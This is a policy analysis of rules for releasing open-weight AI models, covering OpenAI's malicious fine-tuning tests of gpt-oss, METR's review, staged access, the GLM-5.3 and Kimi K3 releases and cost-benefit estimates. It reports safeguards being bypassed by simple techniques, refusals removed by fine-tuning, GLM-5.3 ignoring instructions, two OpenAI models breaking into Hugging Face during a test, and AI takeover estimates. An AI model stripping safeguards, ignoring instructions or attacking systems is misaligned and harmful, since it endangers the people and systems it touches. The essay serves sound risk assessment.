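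Mowshowitz thought one of the biology results in OpenAI's charts showed a potentially substantial jump. He also pointed out that gpt-oss was much smaller and cheaper to run than competing models. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion and fits on a single processor with 80 GB of memory. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they counted only test scores, although how easy a model is to run and fine-tune could also affect how much it adds to the risk.

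### What the tests left out

The researchers lacked the capacity to apply malicious fine-tuning to every other open model, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what those models could do. This error was cautious, since it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, but it means the experiment never measured the difference that rule two requires.

OpenAI also left out AI self-improvement, the third field that its framework tracked. A model counts as High in this field if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. The company tested the released model and found it clearly short of that level. It thought further training was unlikely to change the result because gpt-oss had already been trained on many software and research tasks.

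OpenAI's argument was a forecast, and other researchers have measured large gains from training. The released model's scores also varied widely. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, while Golubev and colleagues report 23%. Differences in the agent software and settings probably explain much of this gap, which is a reason to test more than one set-up before concluding that a model has little untapped ability. The released model may well have been too far below High for training to raise it to that level, but an experiment would have been better evidence than OpenAI's argument.

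The training data were narrow within the two fields that OpenAI did test. The cyber puzzles covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The agents had only basic tools, although earlier studies had found that agents do better when they can hand parts of a task to other agents. Most of the biology tests used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones, so they measured steps an attacker would find difficult rather than the attack itself.

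For these reasons, the highest capability measured is a lower bound on what the model could do after further training. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Eric Wallace, one of the researchers, describing the aim as a rough "upper bound" on possible harm. The model card more accurately says that the cyber results are probably lower bounds.

The researchers advised other developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because small steps could add up to High or Critical levels. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

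### What METR could check

OpenAI announced at the launch that external experts had reviewed its methodology. The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. METR has published an account of its part, which was narrower than a review of the release decision.

OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and records of tests on o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss afterwards. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, but it states that its conclusions did not change.

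METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. It reports that OpenAI counted 9 as adopted, but the figures in METR's own table add up to 8. The model card, which combines the recommendations of all the reviewers, reports that OpenAI acted on 11 of 22. Because of the review, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, reran the models on it, and added training material closer to what the test measures. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out 5 of the 6 urgent recommendations in full, but only 2 of the 6 proposals for additional tests, urgent or not.

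OpenAI also turned down a reviewer's suggestion to measure how well open models could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give, which bears directly on marginal risk. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless substitute tasks, so the comparison would reveal little about real attacks. That is a fair objection to using those tasks, but it leaves the reviewer's question unanswered.

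One possible attacker was outside the scope. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and publishes the result, which other people then use. A release rule for open weights should cover this case, even if the start-up intends no harm.

OpenAI only partly met one urgent recommendation, which was to give clear criteria for High capability. METR asked again after the paper came out. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. It described the classification as a holistic process that also considers threat models and available safeguards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the trained model was not High.

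Outsiders can therefore check parts of the argument but not the decision. For example, they can see that the trained model stayed below the expert score on ProtocolQA, but not whether a higher score would have stopped the release or whether strong results on other tests could have outweighed a low one. Mowshowitz thought combining an absolute threshold with a relative one was the right rule, provided that a bad result would actually have prevented the release. Without the thresholds, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have.

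METR suggested two ways to fix this. A developer could publish its thresholds and keep them the same across models. If it needs to update them as new tests appear, it could share the current version with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation. The second option would also have worked for gpt-oss, since OpenAI was already sharing confidential material with METR.

### Later criticism and the lack of a repeat

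Critics credited OpenAI for doing the training at all. Mowshowitz quotes Steven Adler, who praised the company for fine-tuning the model, seeking outside advice and publishing which recommendations it had rejected. Adler also said OpenAI had once promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models, then failed to keep the promise and quietly removed it.

There was less agreement about the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests but saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss to have met OpenAI's definition of High. Greenblatt still thought the release would make people safer on balance. Mowshowitz considered it a huge mistake because rival developers could train on the model's output and learn from OpenAI's methods, a concern that neither rule covers.

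The paper's description of its role in the release decision has also changed. The original abstract says that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* instead says, in its 2026 ICLR version, that the results led the researchers to believe the net new harm was limited. The later wording is closer to what the experiment can support, since the paper says that it does not make a final determination of risk.

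No outside group appears to have published a repeat of the experiment. An exact repeat would require OpenAI's internal training system and private datasets. The company also has not released the maliciously fine-tuned weights, which would be dangerous to share if the training had worked well. A looser repeat is possible because anyone can download gpt-oss. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* provides software for measuring what a model can do once its safeguards are removed, though its published results don't cover gpt-oss. Measuring C would also mean paying for the training. If an independent team published its budget and scores, readers could see whether OpenAI's ceiling was close to the best that others could reach, even if the threshold remained secret.

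## Staged access when the gap is large

Rule three requires a developer to release a model in stages when the trained ceiling exceeds the shipped score by more than a set amount (G > g). It can delay a model that passes rule one. In the worked example for rule one, a model scored 30 as shipped and 52 after further training. With a margin of 5 and a threshold of 60, its developer could publish the weights. But the gap is 22, so a developer with a maximum gap of 20 would still have to release the model in stages.

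### Why a large gap calls for caution

Developers run many tests on a model as shipped, but further training is expensive, so they will measure its full effect in only a few fields. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity but not for AI self-improvement. If training adds 2 points in the fields where it is tried, the shipped model's scores in other fields are probably a fair guide, but if it adds 22, the developer has reason to doubt all of those scores.

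The measured ceiling is also less certain when the gap is large, because an evaluator finds only part of the improvement possible within the budget. If the evaluator finds a fraction f of it, the true ceiling is S + G/f. The table compares two models that both reached 52 in testing, assuming the evaluator found 70% of the possible improvement.

| | Shipped score | Measured ceiling | Gap | True ceiling if f = 0.7 |
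|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 52 | 22 | 61.4 |
| Model B | 48 | 52 | 4 | 53.7 |

Model A can pass the threshold of 60, but a margin of 5 was too small to reveal this. The same margin was more than enough for Model B.

This also gives one way to choose the maximum gap. The true ceiling reaches the threshold T when the gap is at least

g = (T − C) × f / (1 − f)

With a measured ceiling of 52, a threshold of 60 and f = 0.7, g is about 19 points, so Model A needs staging. This result depends heavily on f, which nobody can observe directly. If the evaluator finds 80% of the improvement instead, g rises to 32 and Model A can go straight to an open download. The best available guide to f is the comparison of older open models that also helps set the safety margin.

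A developer could instead make rule one's margin larger for models with large gaps, but that would block Model A based on an estimate. Staging gives the evaluator time to train the model further and check the estimate.

Defenders need the time too. A security team that tries Model A as shipped learns how an agent scoring 30 behaves, while attackers may soon have one scoring 52. The developer should therefore let defenders use the further-trained version during the early stages. The drawback is that the developer must then store and protect dangerous weights that it never intends to publish.

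### The trigger, the stages and the exits

Before testing, the developer writes down g and whether refusals count towards the gap. Counting them discourages refusal training. Suppose two developers start with the same weights, which anyone can train to score 52. One adds refusal training, which lowers the shipped score to 10, and the other ships the model without refusals at 40. Their gaps are 42 and 12, so only the more careful developer has to delay. If the evaluator subtracts the score without refusals (R), the gap is 12 for both. Models A and B above have no refusals, so both methods give the same gap for them.

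If the gap exceeds the limit, the release could proceed as follows. The numbers are examples, and a developer would have to set its own numbers before the first stage begins.

| Stage | Who gets access | What the evaluator checks | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private testing | Outside evaluators who can train the weights on secure machines, and security teams using the trained version | Whether a larger training budget raises the ceiling | Two more doublings of the budget add less than 2 points each, and the ceiling plus the margin is still below the threshold |
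| Hosted service | Customers, with identity checks for the riskiest functions | How people try to misuse the model, and how many of the flaws it found still need fixing | Maintainers have fixed 80% of the serious flaws, or have had 90 days to do so |
| Open download | Everyone | What other people's fine-tuned versions can do | Nothing, because the developer can't withdraw the weights |

Each condition also needs a written consequence for failure. If private testing raises Model A's ceiling to 56, the total is 61 and rule one blocks the release. If the score is still rising but below the limit, the evaluator continues training. The developer should name who decides and set a date for the decision, or private testing could become a way to withhold a model without admitting it.

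A hosted stage can't replace private testing, because customers normally can't retrain the weights. Monitoring them for a month reveals misuse of the shipped model but almost nothing about what it could do after further training. Hosting can also restrict ordinary tests. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber evaluations on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot AI hosted it.

### Who gets in before everyone else

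*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered system in which a model's openness depends on how far its developer has demonstrated its safety. Most models would remain open downloads. If a frontier model crosses a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, its weights would go only to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank and the American genetics archive dbGaP share medical data. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a closed-off sandbox without receiving the weights.

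Between private testing and open release, a developer could let verified researchers download the weights. Many more outsiders could then measure how capable the model can become with further training, but a single leak would make it public permanently. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 recipients and over 99% with 5,000. Özcan and colleagues propose holding recipients to security standards, which lowers the risk from each one, but the number of recipients still has to stay small.

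The proposal places a model in the restricted tier when its capability exceeds a threshold, regardless of the size of the gap. It would have government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and tests. It also allows that some future models may never qualify for any open tier. A developer using rule three should accept this too, because if every model eventually meets the exit condition, the condition only delays release.

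In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it looked for signs of misuse.

### GLM-5.3: two weeks before the download

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights. Early reports differ on who could use the model. Axios described a tiered programme that gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, and a Wired article reposted by traeai called it a limited release to trusted partners. But according to DoNews' *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (2026), every subscriber to Z.ai's coding plan, which started at $18 a month, could use the model on the day of the announcement.

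KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* probably explains the difference. Z.ai restricted the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme. Two stages therefore ran at once, with the public using a hosted version while partners tested what the model could do to real software.

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names some of the partners, including researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They found flaws in Android, Windows and macOS, among other software. American companies maintain those systems, but all the partners named are Chinese. The partners should include the people who have to fix the flaws. Z.ai partly addressed this by offering open-source maintainers a service that scans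 their projects.

Z.ai intended to use the two weeks to evaluate the model's safety and harden it. According to DoNews, the hardening was meant to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defence. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported on launch day that Z.ai had promised to release the weights within two weeks. Z.ai therefore set an end date for the stage, but it published no test that the model had to pass before the weights were released.

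Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with Z.ai, warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

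Z.ai announced the open weights on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026), by the Italian technology company noze, dates them to 25 August. The files may have been dated before their public release, since KIberblick also gives 28 August for their appearance on Hugging Face.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with about 320 billion parameters, before those of the full model. By 2 September, noze had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full model. The cyber scores on Z.ai's model card are all for the full model. A developer that stages the release of one model in a family should test the others too, especially if they are cheaper to run.

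### The licence

The licence for GLM-5.3 closely follows the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software with almost no restrictions, but Z.ai added one condition. A company that sells access to the model as a service, and whose group has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. According to noze, the condition doesn't apply to finished products that have the model built in, or to companies that only pass requests on to another host. Flash has the plain MIT licence.

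This condition does little to prevent misuse. It applies to the world's largest hosting companies, which can monitor their customers, but not to small hosts or anyone running the model privately. It might make a large host check its safeguards, but a criminal group has no reason to obey a licence, and even organisations with a reputation to lose may ignore one. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms explicitly prohibited.

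### What the later tests found

Z.ai's model card reports no results from the two-week safety evaluation and doesn't describe what the hardening changed. The public evidence comes from outsiders, who published it after the weights were available to download.

The US government's CAISI released its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out, and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's analysis in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on software by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

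Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains from a finding that open ones are unsafe. The comparison with Claude also favours a company that can put filters around its model. But other laboratories can repeat the test because GLM-5.3's weights are public. If the figures hold, even people who can't fine-tune a model can get past its refusals, and the hardening did not prevent this. The hardening may still have helped somewhat, since Z.ai has published no figure from before it. Even if the hardened model had done perfectly on the test, the public would have been protected only until someone published a version with the refusals removed.

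Two further assessments appeared in late October. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that rated the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice that of the previous version, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

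These results came too late to affect the release decision. They agree with Z.ai's own scores from before the release, which showed that the model was much better at attacks than GLM-5.2.

### Kimi K3: a government test before the deadline

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July. They found that it was well below the strongest closed models in hacking ability, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

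| Model | Weights | First assessment by a government institute | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 8 July | 22 days after the weights |
| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July | 23 July | 4 days before the deadline |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 17 September | 20 days after the weights |

The exact release date of Kimi K3's weights is unclear. The institutes' page, updated on 12 August, still gave only the planned date. The weights were probably out by late August, when *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* called Kimi K3 the leading open-weight model and IT之家 ranked it joint first among open models.

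There is also no sign that the assessment changed the schedule. The institutes set no condition for the release and did not recommend a delay. Moonshot AI may have read the results and decided to go ahead, or may have been committed to the date regardless of the results. The order of events was still better than for either GLM model, because a bad result could in principle have stopped the download. But four days is very little time to act on a bad result, and not enough to repeat the tests after further training.

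### What triggered the delays

Z.ai's stated reason for the extra two weeks was the model's advanced cybersecurity capability, which is a judgement about the level of capability. The company was also surprised by how quickly the skill grew during training, but that was a difference between its forecast and the finished model. Z.ai published no score for GLM-5.3 after further training by a downloader, so it had no gap to compare with a limit. For Kimi K3, the assessment gives no reason for the eleven days between the hosted release and the planned download.

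Neither developer applied rule three, and apparently no other developer has either, so a release rule triggered by a measured gap is still a proposal.

Staged access would have been most useful two months earlier, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. An evaluator who assumed an attacker with a developer's resources, and achieved at least two-thirds of Z.ai's later 30-point gain on ExploitBench, would have measured a gap of at least 20 points. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 directly to the public and delayed only its successor. GLM-5.3 may also have a large gap, because Z.ai said at its launch that it might still be far from the limit of what the base model could do.

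### Objections to a gap trigger

The size of the gap is a poor measure of danger. The coding model in the SWE-Master experiment gained over 50 points from further training, but it learned to repair software. A model that scores 70 on a test of attacks before further training and 73 afterward has a gap of only 3 points, but it is far more dangerous than one that goes from 2 to 25. Rule three alone would delay the weaker model and allow the release of the stronger one.

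The formula for g fixes half of this problem. With a threshold of 60, a model with a ceiling of 25 would need an impossible gap of about 82 points to trigger staging. But the formula doesn't apply to the model that scores 70, because it assumes the ceiling is below the threshold. A developer therefore has to apply rule three together with a limit on the ceiling.

The rule may also reward the wrong behaviour. A developer can shrink the gap by teaching the model more about attacks before release, which raises the shipped score but makes the shipped model more dangerous. To discourage this, the developer should report the ceiling alongside the gap, so that nobody mistakes a small gap for a safe model. A developer can also shrink the gap by putting little effort into the further training, which lowers the measured ceiling and makes the test worthless, but an outside evaluator can prevent this.

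A more practical complaint is that a delay without an exit test only postpones the same release. GLM-5.3 shows how this can happen. Noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026) describes Z.ai's public register of flaws that its models had helped find. On 18 August, ten days before the weights were released, the register held 2,436 findings. Of these, 2,383 (about 98%) were still under embargo, meaning that the details were secret, usually to give maintainers time to repair the software. Many of the flaws must still have been open to attack when the weights came out, unless maintainers worked unusually fast.

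A delay can still help, since every flaw repaired in those two weeks is one fewer for the downloaded model to exploit. But the benefit depends on how many people are available to check and repair software. In the CyberGym study, people examined 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes. A model that finds possible flaws faster may just leave more of them waiting to be checked. The hosted stage above therefore ends after 90 days even if maintainers haven't finished. Otherwise one neglected project could hold up the release indefinitely.

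Defenders may also have already used a closed model with similar abilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Anthropic had given selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it, according to Fasano and colleagues. Another two weeks with a similar agent added little for those defenders. This argument is weaker for the hospitals and small companies that didn't get access to Mythos Preview, and it fails for an ability that no closed model has shown before.

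Lawfare goes further and calls the attempt to keep dangerous models away from bad actors an "unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments improve the security of public and private systems to prepare for a time when everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer. This is a strong argument against permanent restrictions but a weaker one against staged access, which is useful because it gives defenders time to make those improvements. The delay achieves nothing if they don't make them, or if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

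Staging also disadvantages defenders who need the weights. While GLM-5.3 was available only as a hosted service, organisations that can't let their code leave their own computers could not use it. Strict rules about who may use a model can also exclude the victims of an attack. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading American models refused to help. It could do so immediately because GLM-5.2's weights were already public.

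## Where the three rules disagree and how to combine them

The three rules use the same measurements, but a model can pass one and fail another, as three invented models show. Alder has a shipped score of 15 and a ceiling of 44, the same as the earlier invented model. Further training takes Birch from 50 to 52 and Cedar from 56 to 60. The threshold is 60, the safety margin 5, the allowance 5 and the maximum gap 20. The best open model already available reaches 45 after the same training. None of the three invented models refuses the test tasks, so each gap is entirely added skill.

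| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped score | 15 | 50 | 56 |
| Trained ceiling | 44 | 52 | 60 |
| Gap | 29 | 2 | 4 |
| Rule one: ceiling plus margin must be below 60 | 49, passes | 57, passes | 65, fails |
| Rule two: lead over the comparator must be at most 5 | −1, passes | 7, fails | 15, fails |
| Rule three: a gap above 20 requires staging | Staged | No staging | No staging |

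A developer that used only rule one could publish Alder and Birch, while rule two alone would let it publish only Alder. If it used only rule three, it would delay Alder, the weakest of the three models, and publish Cedar immediately.

Birch is the hardest model to judge. It scores below the threshold of 60, but publishing it would raise the score of the best model attackers can download by 7 points. If serious harm really begins at 60, rule two blocks a model that is safe to publish. But such a threshold is usually a guess, in which case approaching it slowly makes some sense.

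### When a rival publishes first

Suppose a rival publishes a model with a trained ceiling of 58. Alder trails this new comparator by 14 points and Birch by 6, while Cedar leads it by only 2, so all three now pass rule two even though their weights haven't changed. Cedar still fails rule one, because its ceiling of 60 plus the margin is 65 regardless of the rival's model.

The rival's model would itself have failed both rules, with a total of 63 and a lead of 13, but its developer ignored them.

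Jumps of this size happen. On the public leaderboard for CyberGym, noze found scores of 23.5% for GLM-4.7, 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1, all submitted by Z.ai with the same agent software. A leaked closed model could cause a larger jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, it scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. If one of those US models had leaked that week, the open comparator would have risen by more than 40 points.

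Most people would accept the new result for Birch, which is now well behind the best open model. The real conflict is over Cedar, which rule one blocks and rule two now allows.

### Which decisions are fragile

Only some of these results depend on the choice of budget or margin. Suppose that each doubling of the training budget adds 3 points to Alder, 2 to the original comparator, and half a point each to Birch and Cedar, whose developers have already done most of the useful training. The table shows the results of changing one thing at a time.

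| Change | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Staged | Blocked by rule two | Blocked by rules one and two |
| Four times the budget | Staged | Open download | Blocked by rules one and two |
| Margin of 12 instead of 5 | Staged | Blocked by rules one and two | Blocked by rules one and two |
| 12 points of Alder's gap come from refusals, which the policy doesn't count | Open download | Blocked by rule two | Blocked by rules one and two |
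| Comparator of 58 | Staged | Open download | Blocked by rule one |

Cedar's failure under rule one is the most certain result. Its measured ceiling is at the threshold, so it fails even with no margin. Alder passes rule one unless the margin reaches 16 or the attacker has about thirteen times the assumed budget. Birch fails once the margin reaches 8, and chance alone can account for 6 points on a test of 200 tasks.

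A larger training budget helps Birch under rule two. With four times as much training, Birch reaches 53 and the comparator reaches 49, so Birch's lead shrinks from 7 points to 4. More training always makes rule one harder to pass, but it can make rule two easier when the older comparator has more left to learn. A developer should have to use the same budget for both rules, because otherwise it could assume an attacker with a small budget for rule one and a large budget for rule two.

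Cedar's pass under rule two is also weak. With the earlier standard error of 3.2 points on 200 shared tasks, a measured lead of 2 points is consistent with a true lead of about 7. The evaluator would need around 620 tasks to show with 95% confidence that the lead is within the allowance of 5.

### What each mistake costs

A developer can publish a model that it should have held back, or hold back one that it should have published. Let p be the probability that publishing would do more harm than good, D the net damage if it does, and H what people lose if the developer withholds a model that was safe. Publishing has the lower expected cost when

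p × D < (1 − p) × H

which is the same as p < H / (D + H).

Suppose an evaluator gives Birch a 10% chance of being too dangerous. A mistaken release would do $2 billion of damage, and a mistaken six-month hold would cost users $100 million. The developer could also stage the release over one month. This would cost users a sixth as much as the full hold, and further testing during that month would catch 80% of dangerous models.

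| Decision | Cost if Birch is dangerous | Cost if it is safe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download now | $2,000 million | 0 | $200 million |
| Hold for six months | 0 | $100 million | $90 million |
| One-month stage, then publish if it passes | $400 million | $17 million | $55 million |

The stage is cheapest here because the testing catches more than about 63% of dangerous models, which is the break-even point. If it caught only half, the expected cost would be $115 million and the developer would do better to hold Birch.

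With these figures, the developer should publish immediately only if the chance of danger is below 4.8%. A rival's release doesn't necessarily change that. If nine in ten attackers and nine in ten honest users would use the rival's model anyway, D falls to $200 million and H to $10 million, so the break-even probability is still 4.8%. Rule two's argument that attackers already have something as good therefore works only when attackers can switch more easily than honest users.

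Criminals are sometimes more willing than honest users to switch to another model, because a criminal cares little about a model's licence or country of origin, while a hospital or a ministry may care a great deal. If only half of the honest users would switch, H is $50 million and the break-even probability rises to 20%, which would make publishing Birch the cheaper choice.

The US Commerce Department once weighed the benefits of publishing weights against the risks for all open models together. It exempted published weights from a 2025 export rule, which the government later rescinded, because the benefits of publishing them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*). That may have been right on average, but a developer can't use an average to decide what to do with Cedar.

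### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

For biological weapons, D could be so large that even a very small p matters. In 2025, Anthropic announced that it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Soon afterward, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models with that ability would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year.

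This is an average over many possible years, in most of which nothing terrible happens. Greenblatt used COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, as an example of a pandemic that an attacker might cause, and thought open models would raise the yearly chance of one by somewhat more than 0.1%. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, Greenblatt estimated the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To match that, the ordinary benefits of open weights would have to add 0.1% to 1% to GDP beyond what the same models would add as hosted services, and Greenblatt doubted they were that large.

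Greenblatt nevertheless thought that publishing such models probably did more good than harm, because it could help reduce the larger danger of people losing control of much more capable AI systems later. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected takeovers and other AI disasters to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Outside researchers can retrain open models and study their internal workings, which helps them work on preventing a loss of control. Open models also show the public what AI can do.

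The estimate of deaths is very rough. An added 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people comes to 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000 from such pandemics alone, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the pandemics deadlier. Greenblatt acknowledged that the estimate depends on the number of bioterrorists who are at least slightly competent. A commenter calculated that the estimated deaths would add about 4% to the average death rate from epidemics since 1900, which equals about 2.4 million deaths a year at today's population.

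The estimate also compares open release with a world that may no longer exist, in which nobody publishes models this capable and closed models have good safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models it was compared with, although CAISI didn't check whether the answers would have helped anyone. The next open model causes only some of the 100,000 deaths if an existing one already gives competent help, but the first developer to publish such a model bears most of the responsibility.

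The estimated benefit is even harder to check. 100,000 deaths are about 0.0012% of the world's 8.2 billion people, so open weights would offset a year of those deaths if they lowered the expected share killed in AI disasters from 20% to 19.9988%. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction. Greenblatt conceded that open weights may also help outsiders make AI more capable, which would raise the same risk. The benefit would also be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

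Greenblatt declined to campaign for releasing such models because the deaths seemed likely and the benefits uncertain, but also thought that people worried about losing control of AI shouldn't campaign against release. A company that released one on its own authority would be taking "a unilateral and aggressive action". Greenblatt would accept the decision more readily from an impartial body such as a citizens' assembly. Greenblatt also expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help.

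Rule one therefore still applies to biology. A developer convinced by Greenblatt's argument might set a higher threshold, but developers are poor judges of whether their own products are worth 100,000 lives a year.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, expresses less concern, noting that the median number of deaths in the non-state bioterrorism incidents listed on Wikipedia is zero. But the median is a poor measure of a danger that comes from rare disasters. If attacks killed 30 million people in one year and nobody in the next 299, the median annual death toll would be zero, but the average would be 100,000.

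The post's stronger argument is that AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and that governments will ban open weights after the first small attack. The post acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack before a very deadly one. Further training adds another difficulty, because after a ban people could still train every model already published to the limit of its capabilities.

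### Lambert's second look at cyber risk

Hacking is the danger we now have some experience with. In early autumn 2026, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. When he made this argument, people had been able to download GLM-5.3, which he considered comparable, for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of harm. He expected open models to speed up an existing trend in cyberattacks rather than cause a sudden change.

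A series of serious flaws then emerged in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab, and people named it "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) reconsiders the claim. He largely stands by it, though nervously, and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for what he now calls an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also gives more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

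Lambert still thinks finding a flaw is a long way from doing harm. He cites an experiment in which Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser. The attacks let an attacker read the files on a victim's computer once the victim opened a web page. As Lambert points out, the attacker would still need to set up such a page and get people to visit it.

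A month without a major disaster is weak evidence. Even if open models caused one a year on average, any given month would have a 92% chance of passing without one. The October flaws don't settle the question either, because people could have found them with closed models or with no model at all. Lambert's argument is a good reason to use a smaller D for hacking than for biology, where one success could kill millions, but not to treat the damage as zero.

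The Firefox experiment also shows a weakness in the exit conditions for staged access. If a developer ends a stage when maintainers have fixed most of the serious flaws, the published fixes may show an attacker how to exploit computers that haven't installed them. The condition should count a fix only once users have installed it.

### Research, defence and national independence

The value of H depends on who would lose access. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, compares open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many US military and scientific systems. More than a hundred companies signed the letter, including OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia. Anthropic didn't sign, but replied that it had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. The remaining disagreement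 is about the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, as it is under rule one.

The cyber-defence argument for open models is based on an attack in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, according to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*. OpenAI and its competitors give only a few hundred approved organisations access to their best hacking models, and nobody choosing those organisations can know who will be attacked next. ORF concludes that most countries and companies may have to build their defences on open models for now. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* also takes the incident as evidence that open models make defence easier.

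Hugging Face had skilled engineers who could start using an open model within hours. *The Dual-Use Gap* expresses doubt that small organisations, volunteer maintainers and local governments have the tools or staff to benefit in the same way. An attacker needs only one weak target, while each defender has to secure its own mix of old software and devices. When estimating H, a developer should therefore count the defenders likely to use the weights rather than everyone who could download them.

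Governments have a further reason to want open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and developers disclosed how they built 40 of those. Of those 40, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and four combined that approach with training from scratch, so more than half depend on weights that someone else published.

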